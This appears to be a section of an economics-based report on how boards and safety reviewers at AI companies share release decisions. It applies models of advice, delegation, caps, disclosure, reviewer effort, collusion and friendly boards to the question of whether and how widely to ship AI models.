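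In the example, when the reviewer with h = 35 recommends shipping, the overseer learns that p is below 2.9%, and so about 1.4% on average. Shipping is worthwhile at that risk, so the overseer follows the recommendation. The overseer would prefer to hold the models between 2% and 2.9%, but cannot tell which ones they are. When the reviewer with h = 20 recommends shipping, the average risk is 2.5%, and shipping would lose money. The overseer therefore ignores the recommendation and holds everything, which costs 0.1, compared with 0.225 under delegation.

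A lenient reviewer loses from this too, because the overseer never ships what they recommend. Garfagnini and colleagues show that such a reviewer would gain by committing to a stricter standard. If the reviewer with h = 20 could credibly promise to recommend only models with a risk slightly under 4%, the overseer would ship them. A team that wants more releases may therefore have a selfish reason to welcome a strict published standard.

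The result also depends on what the overseer would do without advice. If most models are safe enough that the overseer would normally release them, even a very lenient reviewer's objection deserves attention, because a reviewer who favors release objects only when the risk is high.

### A chief executive who always ships

Now suppose the board counts an accident as 50, but the chief executive makes the decision and counts it as 10. The chief executive is willing to ship at any risk below 10%, and since the risk in this model never exceeds that, always ships. Even honest advice doesn't change the decision. If the reviewer proved that p is 9%, the chief executive would still ship. The board's expected loss is 1.6.

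If the board gives the reviewer a veto, the chief executive proposes every model and the reviewer blocks the ones above 1/h. The outcome is the same as if the reviewer decided alone, so the board's loss drops to 0.018 with h = 35 and to 0.025 with h = 100. Even the reviewer with h = 20, whose advice the board itself would ignore, reduces the loss from 1.6 to 0.225. (A ban on releases would reduce it further, to 0.1, but a company that lives by selling models is unlikely to keep one for long.)

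The veto is valuable only because the chief executive would ship against the advice. When the reviewer with h = 100 says "hold", the risk is between 1% and 10%, or 5.5% on average. A chief executive who counts the harm as 30 would not want to ship at that risk either, so the veto would add nothing.

A board usually can't observe how much its chief executive cares about avoiding an accident. It might check whether the chief executive has followed the reviewers' advice in the past, but a perfect record is ambiguous. The chief executive may share the reviewers' caution, or the reviewers may have learned not to recommend anything the chief executive would reject.

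### The case for a more cautious reviewer

In the example, the ideal reviewer has h = 50, the same as the board. No board could choose a reviewer that precisely, so it has to consider which kind of mistake leads to a smaller loss. A reviewer who counts the harm double (h = 100) lowers the threshold from 2% to 1%. One who counts it half (h = 25) raises the threshold to 4%, and the resulting loss is four times as large. Excess caution leads to a loss of at most 0.1, which occurs when the reviewer blocks everything, while the loss from extreme leniency can reach 1.6.

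A more cautious reviewer can also compensate for weak tests. Suppose the tests uncover only half of the true risk, perhaps because the testers had two days when they needed a month. A reviewer with h = 50 will then ship models whose true risk is as high as 4%, and the board will lose 0.1, the same as if it had hired a well-informed reviewer with h = 25. With the same tests, a reviewer with h = 100 will ship models with a true risk of up to 2%, which is the limit the board wanted.

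The company may also bear only part of the damage. If an accident does 100 in total damage and the company bears 50 of it, the public would prefer a threshold of 1%. The reviewer with h = 100 is then slightly too cautious for the board but uses exactly the threshold the public prefers.

These results assume that most models are too dangerous to ship unexamined. If p instead lay between 0 and 3%, the overseer would ship by default. Always shipping would lose about 0.08 and never shipping about 0.33, while the reviewers with h = 25 and h = 100 would each lose 0.08. An overseer would start to ignore objections from anyone more cautious than h = 100, because those objections would no longer distinguish dangerous models from the rest well enough. If the reviewer had a veto, the overseer couldn't ignore the objections, and the company would be stuck with the reviewer's excess caution. The case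 for a cautious reviewer is therefore fairly strong for the first model with a new dangerous ability and much weaker for a small update to a model that has caused no trouble.

### Advice on a graded decision

Most approvals have more than two possible outcomes. A company can release an AI model to a few testers, to paying customers or to everybody, and with tighter or looser safeguards. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model of advice on such decisions. In it, a better-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Sending the message is free, and the receiver cannot verify it. Economists call this "cheap talk".

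Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by behaving differently, the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in. The theorem was right, but Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof and repaired it in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*.

Economists most often use the "uniform-quadratic" case for calculations. Let s, the state, be the widest release that would be prudent for a particular model. It lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the reviewer sees it. The overseer wants a release of width s, while the reviewer wants one of width s + b, where b is the bias. The reviewer could choose a width above 1, which is never prudent. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual release and the one it wanted,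 so one large error is worse than several small ones of the same total size. The results for a reviewer who leans towards caution are the mirror image.

If b = 0.1 and the overseer believed exact reports, the reviewer would report a figure 0.1 too high. The overseer would learn to subtract 0.1, the reviewer would then add more, and exact figures would soon be uninformative. The reviewer can still credibly give a vaguer report of whether s is below or above 0.3, and the overseer responds with the midpoint of that interval, 0.15 or 0.65. At s = 0.3 the reviewer wants a release of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so the reviewer gains nothing by exaggerating. The squared error averages w²/12 within an interval of width w, so the overseer's expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031.

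A reviewer who favours release conveys more information with a warning than with a reassurance, because the reassuring report covers the wider of the two intervals, from 0.3 to 1.

As the bias grows, the reviewer can credibly make fewer distinctions. The reviewer can credibly send three different reports only if the bias is below about 0.08, and two only if it is below 0.25. At b = 0.3 the overseer learns nothing from the advice, so it sets the release at 0.5 every time and loses 0.083.

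The overseer discounts the exaggeration, so the release is right on average and the reviewer gains nothing from being biased. Both sides would be better off if the reviewer could be more precise. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, show that with enough disagreement, introducing communication can instead help the decision maker and hurt the person with the information. They suggest that this may be why people sometimes avoid discussing a matter before someone else decides it. A review team in that position would prefer not to be asked for its early impressions.

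### Delegation when the decision is graded

If the overseer hands over the decision, the reviewer sets the release at s + b. The release is then always too wide by b, so the overseer's loss is b², which is 0.010 at b = 0.1. This is about a third of the loss when the reviewer only advises.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that the result holds more widely. An overseer does better by delegating to a better-informed reviewer than by asking for advice, unless their conflict is too large relative to the overseer's uncertainty. A delegated decision uses everything the reviewer knows but is off by a fixed amount, while a decision based on advice is right on average but uses much less information. In the uniform-quadratic case, delegation is better until b reaches about 0.29. At b = 0.3, the expected loss from delegation is 0.090, and the overseer does slightly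 better by ignoring the reviewer.

Advice and delegation work equally well in the ship-or-hold example, which seems to conflict with Dessein's result. Garfagnini and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of options. When the overseer can only ship or hold, a one-word recommendation contains everything the reviewer would use to decide, so it matters little whether a trusted reviewer advises or decides. It matters more when the question is how widely to release a model and with which safeguards.

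Dessein also finds cases in which the overseer should give control to an intermediary. Suppose the testers have a bias of 0.3 and the board gives the decision to a safety lead with a bias of 0.15. The testers are closer to the safety lead than to the board, so they can make two credible reports to the safety lead and none to the board. The board's loss falls to 0.066, compared with 0.083 from direct advice and 0.090 from full delegation to the testers. If the testers' bias were 0.1, a safety lead halfway between them and the board would produce a larger loss than full delegation, because the testers' bias is already small.

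### Putting a cap on the reviewer

The overseer can also delegate within limits. The overseer cannot pay the reviewer according to the outcome, but can fix a set of permitted decisions in advance and let the reviewer choose freely among them. This idea goes back to the economist Bengt Holmström's work, including *On The Theory of Delegation* (1980). Alonso and Matouschek (2008) worked out the best set in *Optimal delegation*. It is a single interval when the overseer's and reviewer's preferences are similar enough.

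If the reviewer always wants a wider release than the overseer does, the overseer only needs to set an upper limit. In the uniform-quadratic case, the best limit is 1 − b.

| | Loss at b = 0.1 | Loss at b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Full delegation | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Delegation capped at 1 − b | 0.0087 | 0.054 |

At b = 0.3 the cap is 0.7. When s is below 0.4, the reviewer gets their preferred release and the loss is 0.09, as under full delegation. For all other models the reviewer chooses the cap. Since 0.7 is the middle of the range from 0.4 to 1, the release is too wide for some of these models and too narrow for others, and their average loss is 0.03. Weighting the two groups by size gives an overall average loss of 0.054.

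The best cap forbids every release between 0.7 and 1, even those that would have been prudent. The overseer accepts this because the reviewer would otherwise choose such releases far too often. The cap helps more when the bias is large. It improves on full delegation by about an eighth at b = 0.1 and by two-fifths at b = 0.3.

When preferences are further apart, a single interval may no longer be best. Melumad and Shibano found that with enough disagreement the best rule is discontinuous, so a slightly different report can move the decision to a clearly different level. An overseer following such a rule might permit a small trial or a broad release, but nothing in between.

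### Are capability thresholds caps?

A cap in Holmström's sense applies to the decision, which everyone can see, so the overseer can check that no release went beyond 0.7 without knowing anything about the model's risk. The fixed limits in OpenAI's 2023 framework, which barred the release of any model that scored above "medium", applied instead to the risk itself, which the overseer learns about from the reviewer. A reviewer who wants to ship a borderline model can conclude that it scored "medium", and the rule then has the same effect as a promise to follow the reviewer's advice.

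A threshold comes closer to a cap when the overseer can verify which side of it a model is on. A threshold for the computing power used in training would qualify, and so might one for the result of an automated test with a complete log, although a team can keep a test score down by testing lightly. Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model may help research its successors is closer still to a cap, because it applies whatever the reviewers find and anyone with access to the records can check whether the company observed it.

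A cap also works only when the decision can vary by degree. If the only choices are to ship or to hold, the overseer's only way to limit a reviewer who is too keen to ship is to forbid shipping. A company that releases in stages can let the safety team approve a trial with a thousand users and reserve anything larger for the board.

Caps restrain reviewers who are too keen to release. If reviewers are too cautious, a floor can, for instance, require them to approve a limited trial unless they can name a specific danger. OpenAI's rule that its advisory group cannot filibuster is a blunter remedy for excessive caution, since it lets the leadership go ahead without the group.

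### Overseers who keep a veto or have their own information

Many overseers delegate but keep a veto. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, gives the example of school districts in Oregon and New York that must put their spending proposals to the voters. Dessein finds that keeping a veto usually makes the overseer worse off unless the conflict is extreme. This is probably because the reviewer shapes proposals around what the overseer will accept, so some of the reviewer's knowledge is lost, as it is when the reviewer only gives advice. According to Garfagnini and colleagues, Marino found instead that a veto can beat delegation even when the agent's bias is small, because it discourages the agent from proposing poor projects.

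Dessein's finding concerns a veto held by the person who knows less. In the example of the chief executive who always ships, the reviewer holds the veto and also knows the risk, so Dessein's argument does not count against that veto.

A board may also have its own evidence, such as a report from an outside assessor. Garfagnini and colleagues extend their model to an overseer who receives a separate signal about the project. They compare asking the reviewer for advice, delegating the decision only when the overseer's own evidence is inconclusive, and requiring both the reviewer and the overseer to vote in favour. Advice works best because the reviewer can express degrees of confidence, which the overseer can combine with their own evidence. If the reviewer can answer only yes or no, advice and conditional delegation work equally well.

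Requiring both to agree ranks last, which is a little surprising because it sounds safe. In the model, the reviewer leans towards acceptance and knows that a yes vote counts only if the overseer also votes yes. The reviewer can therefore be less careful and rely on the overseer to catch the bad projects. This is a concern for Anthropic's rule that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must both approve a decision, if each relies on the other to be strict. But the model measures success by the preferences of one of the two voters, so a board that doesn't completely trust either of them may still prefer to require both approvals.

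Garfagnini and colleagues also find that, at least in the case they work through, an overseer with some information should never delegate unconditionally, because the overseer's own evidence will occasionally be strong enough that it should decide the matter. When that evidence is weaker, the overseer can gain by promising beforehand to give it less weight than they would later like to. The reviewer then knows that a recommendation to accept will sometimes lead to acceptance despite unfavourable evidence, and so takes more care before recommending acceptance.

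### Where the assumptions fail

In both worked examples the overseer knows the reviewer's bias. Suppose instead that the reviewer in the ship-or-hold case is equally likely to have h = 20 or h = 100, and the overseer cannot tell which. Delegation then loses 0.125 on average, more than the 0.1 lost by holding everything. Advice doesn't help, because most recommendations to ship come from the lenient type and the average risk when the reviewer recommends shipping is about 2.2%, so the overseer ignores them and holds everything. An overseer who knew the reviewer's type would follow the cautious reviewer, ignore the lenient one and lose 0.0625 on average. Garfagnini and colleagues cite earlier work by Ottaviani in which uncertainty about the bias also makes advice better than delegation for graded decisions.

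An overseer could learn the reviewer's bias from past decisions only by knowing how risky the models were in general, which is among the things the reviewer was hired to find out. If the overseer knew that risks were spread evenly up to 10%, a long record would distinguish the reviewer with h = 20, who would clear half of all models, from the one with h = 100, who would clear a tenth. The overseer would learn even less from accidents, because at a risk of 2% a company would expect only one accident in fifty releases.

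Like most of the research, the examples also treat each decision as a choice along a single dimension. Kleiner sets out to relax this limitation in *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*. A real approval covers access, safeguards, timing and monitoring together, and the reviewer may be lenient about one and strict about another. The problem also changes when decisions are repeated. In *Dynamic Nonmonetary Incentives*, Bird and Frug (2016) study an agent who privately sees which opportunities have come up and needs the overseer's consent to act on them. The overseer can reward useful conduct with later permissions instead of money. On the same principle, a safety team that quickly approves a harmless update might be allowed to choose its own research project next quarter. Such bargains would be hard to see from a written framework.

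A more basic problem is that the reviewer may not know p. If the reviewer with h = 35 learns the risk only half the time and otherwise knows no more than the overseer, the expected loss rises from 0.018 to 0.059, because this reviewer sensibly holds whatever they could not assess. A reviewer with h = 15 who had learned nothing would ship everything. Ball and Gao (2024) show that an overseer may want to forbid the decision an uninformed agent would favour, to give the agent a reason to investigate.

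Some models assume that information is verifiable, so people can withhold it but not lie. Models based on Crawford and Sobel assume that people can lie without penalty. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers the intermediate case, in which people can lie but lying carries a penalty. AI evaluators are probably in this position, because colleagues or test logs could expose a false report. As the penalty for misreporting rises, an overseer can learn more from advice and has less reason to give up the decision.

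The calculated gains from delegating a graded decision depend on the overseer not changing the reviewer's choice. At b = 0.1, a reviewer who sets the release at 0.6 reveals that s is 0.5, and the overseer will want to change the release to 0.5. Once the reviewer expects this, they will start from a higher figure, and the arrangement turns back into advice, with a loss of 0.031 instead of 0.010 under delegation. Delegation is therefore fragile when it rests on informal restraint of the kind Aghion and Tirole describe, in which the overseer keeps the right to reverse a decision but usually holds back.

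The board's temptation to interfere also changes with the market. If a rival's launch raises the value of a release from 1 to 3, a board that counts an accident as a loss of 50 will want to ship at any risk below 6%. A reviewer with a 2% threshold, which suited the board a month earlier, will now block models that the board wants to release.

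## Models of how reviewers search for and report bad news

If a board releases an AI system against its reviewer's advice, the reviewer will remember this when deciding how hard to test the next one. Most models of delegation leave this out because the reviewer in them already knows the risk, whereas in practice someone has to find the flaws first.

### Being overruled and the will to search

This search is central to Aghion and Tirole's theory of authority. A simple example based on their theory shows how strongly the reviewer's effort depends on the overseer's response. Suppose an AI model has one serious flaw. The reviewer finds it with probability e, at a personal cost of ce²/2, so each further increase in e costs more than the last. If the company fixes the flaw, the reviewer gains v, which might be professional pride or a better reputation. The overseer acts on a finding with probability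 a. The reviewer's expected gain is then ave − ce²/2, which is largest at e = av/c. The results below use v/c = 0.8.

| Share of findings the overseer acts on | Chance the reviewer finds the flaw | Chance the company fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 75% | 60% | 45% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 25% | 20% | 5% |

If the overseer acts on half of the reviewer's findings instead of all of them, the chance that the company fixes a flaw falls from 80% to 20%, because the reviewer searches half as hard and the overseer ignores half of what they find. Of the 60 percentage points lost, 40 come from flaws nobody finds, so an inquiry into ignored warnings would turn up only the other 20. A chain of approval makes matters worse. If a safety lead passes on 80% of findings and the chief executive acts on 80% of those, neither seems especially dismissive, but the reviewer searches less and the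 company fixes the flaw only 33% of the time.

Harm to reviewers who report flaws has a similar effect. Let c = 1 and v = 0.8, and suppose that damaged relations with colleagues reduce the reviewer's payoff from reporting a flaw by 0.4. The chance of finding the flaw falls to 40% if the overseer acts on every finding, and to zero if the overseer acts on half. If the company instead pays a bonus of 0.4 for each finding, the chance returns to 80% even when the overseer acts on only half. But the company still fixes only half of the flaws found, and reviewers may now report trivial ones for the money.

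In Aghion and Tirole's own model, the overseer isn't careless at all. She investigates too, and the better informed she is, the more often she overrules the subordinate and the less work they do. Suppose the overseer has an even chance of learning the answer herself, and her favourite option is worth half as much to the reviewer as their own. With v/c still at 0.8, the reviewer learns the answer with probability 0.4 if she holds the authority and 0.6 if they do. (It is not 0.8, because a reviewer in charge can still fall back on whatever the overseer has found.)

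This implies that the company should hand over the decision, or at least rarely interfere. But a promise to interfere rarely is hard to believe from someone with the power and knowledge to interfere. Aghion and Tirole suggest that overload can make the promise credible, since an overseer with too many subordinates has no time to second-guess them. They find that a firm does best to take on more subordinates than would be profitable if nobody's effort changed. An overseer might also build a reputation for overruling people only on important matters. This works well for a division manager's purchasing decisions but badly for safety review. Few things matter more to the chief executive than a flaw that would delay the flagship model, so reviewers would expect interference where the company most needs them to search.

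Delegation can also reduce the reviewer's effort if they are content to hold every model, or approve every model, without investigating. Aghion and Tirole's remedy, like Ball and Gao's, is to forbid in advance the option the reviewer would choose without investigating.

They also consider early leads, meaning partial information that would help the overseer investigate. In their model, a reviewer who makes the decision has no reason to hide these leads. A reviewer who can be overruled compares the chance that an informed overseer will do what the reviewer wants with the chance that the reviewer will find the answer alone and get their way. If the first is 50% and the second 60%, the reviewer keeps the lead private. An advisory team that distrusts its chief executive may therefore pass on less than a team with a veto, even though information is the advisers' only means of influencing the outcome.

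Checking can still be useful. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with models of monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzlement or tax evasion, and more checking simply improves behaviour. Some safety review work is like this. For example, an overseer can check whether the evaluators ran the planned tests for the planned number of hours, which seems unlikely to discourage initiative. But deciding whether a strange result amounts to a danger takes judgement, and if an overseer keeps remaking that decision, the team will probably exercise less judgement of its own.

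The model assumes that a subordinate who has learned nothing will admit it, because an uninformed recommendation could be disastrous for them too. This assumption fits safety teams poorly, because an evaluator who has learned nothing can write "threshold not reached" without revealing their ignorance.

### Rewarding what the company can measure

Bonuses can partly replace authority. Aghion and Tirole give the example of General Electric in the 1980s, whose headquarters ran the mature businesses through budgets and bonuses but was closely involved in aerospace and medical equipment, where good bonuses were harder to design. They are also hard to design for safety review, because a company can count the reports a team finishes and the days each one takes, but not the failures the team would have found with more care.

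Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that rewarding one task can draw effort away from another. Suppose a reviewer on a fixed salary is willing to spend ten days on each model and doesn't mind how those days are divided between the standard report and a search for unfamiliar failures. The company asks for five days of each, and the reviewer complies. If the company then adds a bonus for early reports, even a small one leads the reviewer to spend all ten days on the report, because a day of searching now earns less than a day of reporting.

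Holmström and Milgrom therefore advise keeping the reward for the measurable task weak, and sometimes paying a flat salary even though speed is valuable and easy to measure. Another option is to divide the jobs, so that one person gets a bonus for managing the schedule and another gets a salary for searching for problems.

The flat salary works only if reviewers do some careful work without a specific reward. That seems plausible for people who chose safety as a career, but less so for engineers temporarily assigned from a product team. The argument also assumes that careful search and writing the standard report compete for reviewers' attention. If careful search made the report quicker to write, a bonus for speed would do less harm. A company can also reward speed unintentionally by promoting people who helped with launches, even if reviewers' contracts include no bonus for it.

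This advice conflicts with the case for paying reviewers per finding. The number of findings is another measurable output, so a team paid by that count will favour flaws that are quick to find and easy to document over one that might take a month to investigate.

### Telling the boss what the boss expects

A manager who can't measure how carefully a reviewer works could judge it by impression. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed why this leads subordinates to agree with their superiors. The manager doesn't know the truth, so they can only judge a reviewer's report by comparing it with their own view.

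Suppose a reviewer's tests point to a 6% risk of an accident. If the reviewer has no idea what the manager thinks, 6% is the best figure to report, because a sensible manager's view is likely to be near the truth. If the reviewer has heard that the manager expects about 2%, a figure in between, perhaps 4%, will get a better appraisal. The manager then reads the 4% as independent evidence that the risk is fairly low, when it partly reflects the manager's own opinion. The company's attempt to reward good work causes this distortion, even if nobody dislikes bad news.

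Prendergast finds that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay altogether to keep its workers honest. He also expects firms with this problem to centralise decisions more. Both remedies reduce workers' effort, and Aghion and Tirole would recommend roughly the opposite of centralisation to a company whose reviewers have stopped searching.

Prendergast's trade-off may be avoidable. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) reply in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can get both hard work and truthful reports, with no loss. But this result is for the best possible contract, and a safety team whose pay depends on an ordinary annual appraisal still faces the trade-off.

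An easier remedy is for overseers to keep their opinion of a model to themselves until the reviewer submits the report. The drawback is that overseers may also withhold useful information. For example, a reviewer who knows that a model will have access to hospital records can look for the failures that matter there. Overseers can reduce this problem by telling reviewers how the company will use the model but not how safe they think it is.

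Secrecy won't help if the reviewer slants the advice to get it accepted. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an adviser who knows more about several projects than the decision-maker does. The adviser mostly shares the decision-maker's aims but ignores the value of rejecting every project. The adviser therefore leans towards the project that looks better at first sight, even when another would be better for both of them. A safety team choosing between two safeguards might recommend the familiar one because it fears that the chief executive would reject the better, less familiar one and do nothing. The slant doesn't come from pay, and Che and colleagues find that some of it remains even under the best rules the decision-maker could set without using money.

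### Silence and test results

Reviewers can't slant a complete test log as easily as an estimate, but they can still withhold it. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that under certain conditions reviewers gain nothing by withholding it.

Suppose a test gives a safety score from 1 to 5, with 5 the safest and every score equally likely, and the team wants the overseer to think as well of the model as possible. If every team kept quiet, the overseer would assume the average score, 3, so a team with a 4 or a 5 would prefer to show its result. The overseer would then know that a silent team has at most a 3 and would assume a 2, so a team with a 3 would also prefer to show its result. A team with a 2 would do the same for the same reason. The overseer would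 therefore treat silence as a 1 and learn every team's score, even though no rule requires teams to report it.

The argument works only if the overseer is suspicious, knows which way the team leans, and is sure that the team has a result. Ronald Dye dropped the last condition in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). If teams fail to run the test half the time, for innocent reasons, the overseer can't treat every silent team as the worst case. In the example, teams with a 3 or more still show their results, but those with a 1 or a 2 keep quiet and pass for teams that never ran the test. The overseer assumes a score of about 2.6 for every silent team, and two in seven of those teams are hiding a bad result.

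Even if only one team in a hundred fails to run the test, a team with the worst result, a 1, still gains by keeping quiet. The gain is small because the overseer assumes that a silent team's result is about 1.1. A company can therefore get most of the benefit of eliminating untested models by making them rare.

The practical advice is to let the overseer see whether anyone ran the test, which requires less than letting them see and understand the result. A list of tests fixed before the model arrives would help, as would software that records each run automatically. OpenAI's Control Room, which gives every research task an identifier, might provide such a record for tests that go through it. The two evaluators in the invented case, whose runs crashed, would then have had to explain a gap in the record. Tests they never thought of would not be on the list, so they would not have had to explain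 leaving those out.

A register can also discourage people from looking. A reviewer who may keep a bad result private takes no risk by running an extra test. If every run goes automatically to the overseer, a bad result can bring trouble, so the reviewer may prefer to run only the tests on the list. Complete records address Dye's problem, but they can limit the freedom to explore that Aghion and Tirole's problem calls for. A company could reasonably record the tests on the list automatically, since a missing run there is informative, and leave informal probing unrecorded until someone finds a result worth writing up. It would then rely on reviewers to report what they find outside the list, so it would have to make reporting safe.

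### Favours between reviewers and launch teams

Reviewers may also keep quiet as a favour. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) adds a supervisor to the usual model of an overseer and a worker. The supervisor gathers evidence about the worker for the overseer, and can hide the evidence but not forge it. The worker would reward the supervisor for hiding it. Inside a company the reward is seldom money, but it might be support for a promotion or just a pleasant working life.

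Suppose a launch team would lose 10 if a flaw came to light. It can offer the reviewer up to 10 in favours to hide the flaw, but these would be worth only 6 to the reviewer. To keep the reviewer honest, the company has to make reporting the flaw worth at least 6. It could offer a reward of that size. It could also make favours harder to trade, for example by keeping launch managers out of decisions about reviewers' promotions, so that 10 in favours would be worth only 3 to the reviewer. Or it could reduce what the launch team stands to lose. If the team lost only 5 from an honest delay, it would offer at most 5 in favours, worth 3 to the reviewer at the original rate. A company that stops punishing launch teams for flaws found in testing can therefore spend less on rewarding reviewers who report them.

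The case for rewarding incriminating evidence depends on the evidence being right. In *Supervisory Efficiency and Collusion in a Multiple-Agent Hierarchy*, Che, Huang and Zhang (2021) model a supervisor who can misread workers' effort and can also collude with one or more of them. They find a trade-off between the two problems. In safety testing, where false alarms are common, a reward large enough to outbid the launch team would also pay reviewers for false alarms, which would hurt careful launch teams.

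Keeping reviewers at a distance from engineers protects against favours but means reviewers learn less. Rotating reviewers each year would weaken their ties to a launch team while keeping them close to it, but each departing reviewer would take away much of what they had learned about the system.

### Two teams with opposite jobs

Companies usually ask a safety team for a balanced assessment of the evidence for and against release. In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole give a reason to ask two teams instead. They assume that the company can reward people based on the decision it reaches, but not on how much evidence they collected.

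Suppose one search looks for evidence that a model is safe and another looks for evidence that it is dangerous. Each costs 1 and succeeds half the time. The company's default plan is, say, a limited trial. Evidence of safety alone moves it towards a wide release, and evidence of danger alone moves it towards a halt. If both searches succeed, the evidence cancels out and the trial goes ahead.

A single investigator who earns a bonus whenever the plan changes has a 50% chance of earning it after one search. After two searches the chance is still 50%, because the plan changes only if exactly one of them succeeds. The second search adds work without improving the chance of a bonus, so no bonus is large enough to make an honest investigator do it. The problem is worse if the investigator can hide evidence, because they might do both searches and, if both succeed, suppress one result to collect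 the bonus.

With two advocates, one earns the bonus if the company releases the model widely and the other earns it if the company halts. Each earns the bonus when their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens a quarter of the time if both search. A bonus above 4 is enough to make both search. Each would still like to hide evidence that helps the other side, but the other advocate is now searching for that evidence.

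An AI company using this design would have one team build the argument for release and reward another for refuting it. The design assumes that both teams can get the evidence. In most companies the developers control the model, the logs and the computing time, and an opposing team that has to ask them for access will lose many arguments it should have won. The design also assumes that an overseer can judge between two expert but biased accounts, which would be hard for a board that couldn't understand the raw results. The teams have little reason to share early leads with each other, so they will duplicate some searches.

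This arrangement should suit a company that worries mainly about favours between reviewers and launch teams, because a launch team would find it hard to win over someone whose income depends on stopping the launch. It should be less suitable for a company that worries mainly about false alarms, because an advocate for halting a model has the same incentive to find a danger whether or not it exists.

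### When a strict board hears less

Most remedies for hidden evidence and favours involve more scrutiny, but in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005; final version 2007), more scrutiny can leave a board knowing less. The board advises the chief executive and monitors by stepping in to impose its own choice of project. It does both better when it knows more about the firm, and most of what it knows comes from the chief executive.

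The chief executive learns something about the available projects and then decides whether to tell the board. If the board leaves the choice of project to the chief executive, sharing this information brings better advice. But sharing also helps the board see which other projects were possible, so the chief executive is more likely to lose control of the decision. More independent directors monitor more intensively, and past some level of independence the chief executive stops sharing. Shareholders may then be better off with a friendlier board that interferes less, because the chief executive will tell it more.

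Adams and Ferreira doubt that a board could instead punish silence effectively, because part-time directors may not know what information they are missing. This is Dye's problem one level higher, with the chief executive staying silent instead of the team.

They also consider having different people advise and monitor the chief executive, as in several European countries where a supervisory board monitors and a management board runs the firm. The chief executive can then ask for advice without sharing information with the monitor, and shareholders no longer lose anything by making the monitor more independent. Audit committees achieve some of this separation within a single board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could do the same for safety, but only partly, because it is itself a committee of the board.

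The argument for a friendly board assumes that the chief executive wants the board's advice. That is reasonable for an acquisition or a new market, but directors may have little advice that the chief executive values on whether a model's safeguards will hold. A friendly board would then give up scrutiny for nothing in return. The trade-off is more likely to appear lower in the organization. An evaluator who reports a strange result to the safety lead often wants help, such as more computing time or a second opinion, and will ask more readily if asking doesn't look like failure.

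### A chief executive who can ask an AI system

*Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, a working paper by Ferreira and Li (2025, revised August 2026), analyses how the bargain between a chief executive and the board changes when the chief executive can get advice from AI instead. In the model, the chief executive finds a business problem, tries to solve it and learns whether the solution is right. If it is wrong, the chief executive can ask the board, ask an AI system in private, or say nothing. The board gives better advice than the AI system, but asking the board reveals that the chief executive couldn't solve the problem, and a tough board will then look for a replacement.

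Shareholders choose π, the probability that the board turns out to be tough. Let B be what staying in the job is worth to the chief executive and w the bonus for a solved problem. The board solves the problem with probability 1 − η and the AI system with probability κ. A chief executive who is stuck will ask the board only if

(1 − η)w + (1 − π)B ≥ κw + B.

The left side of the inequality is the expected payoff from asking the board, and the right side is the payoff from asking the AI system and keeping quiet. The inequality holds only if π is at most (1 − η − κ)w/B, so shareholders must accept a gentler board when the AI system is more capable.

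In one of Ferreira and Li's illustrations, the board solves 60% of problems, and the best value of π without AI is 0.50. If the chief executive can consult an AI system that solves 20% of the problems the chief executive can't, the best value of π falls to about 0.28. Part of the drop comes from pay, because a chief executive who gets stuck can fall back on the AI system. Shareholders can therefore offer a smaller bonus, which gives the chief executive less reason to ask the board for help.

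The chief executive never consults the AI system in this outcome, because the shareholders have made the board gentle enough that the chief executive asks the board instead. The option to consult the AI still hurts the firm, because the gentler board keeps some chief executives when a better replacement is available. Those chief executives don't gain from this, because their pay falls to match. AI that improves the chief executive's own skill also leads to a gentler board, but in that case the firm gains overall.

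Directors can use AI too. If it makes them better advisers, shareholders can have a tougher board, but the improvement has to be large. In the example, the board would have to solve 92% of problems instead of 60% to offset a system that solves 20% and get back to 0.50. If AI instead helps the board discover problems on its own, nothing changes, because the arrangement already induces the chief executive to tell the board everything.

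Ferreira and Li have deals and strategy in mind, but their reasoning applies to any overseer who needs a subordinate both to work and to admit difficulty. They give sales and procurement as examples. A junior evaluator who can't interpret a result might likewise ask an AI system instead of the safety lead. Ferreira and Li cite experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro in which people with access to AI advice largely stopped answering "I don't know". They gave more answers and were more confident, but their answers were less often correct. A safety lead who never hears "I don't know" loses one of the better signs that a test needs repeating.

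Ferreira and Li assume that the board can't prove that a chief executive withheld something, because nobody can describe a future business problem in a contract. They acknowledge that honest communication would be easier if the board could prove it. A fixed list of safety tests is much easier to describe in advance, so a company that can't accept a gentler board could have its board be strict about those tests and still leave the chief executive room to raise a half-understood worry.

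They also assume a limit on severance pay. Without it, shareholders could choose the toughest possible board and offer enough severance to make honesty safe for the chief executive, as long as replacing a weak chief executive is worth more to the firm than the job is worth to its holder. American tax law restricts such payments to chief executives by penalising severance much above three times base salary. A safety lead's job is worth far less to its holder than a chief executive's, so a guaranteed payment could probably cover the risk of reporting bad news without reaching any such limit.

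## Laboratory and field experiments on delegation and biased reviewers

In the models, reviewers and overseers know their own interests and pursue them sensibly. Experiments can test whether people behave like that. Researchers assign people at random to different arrangements, so a difference in behaviour probably comes from the arrangement and not from the kind of person who would choose it. The participants have been auditors, procurement officers and paid volunteers. None was reviewing an AI model, so how far each result applies to AI companies is a separate judgement.

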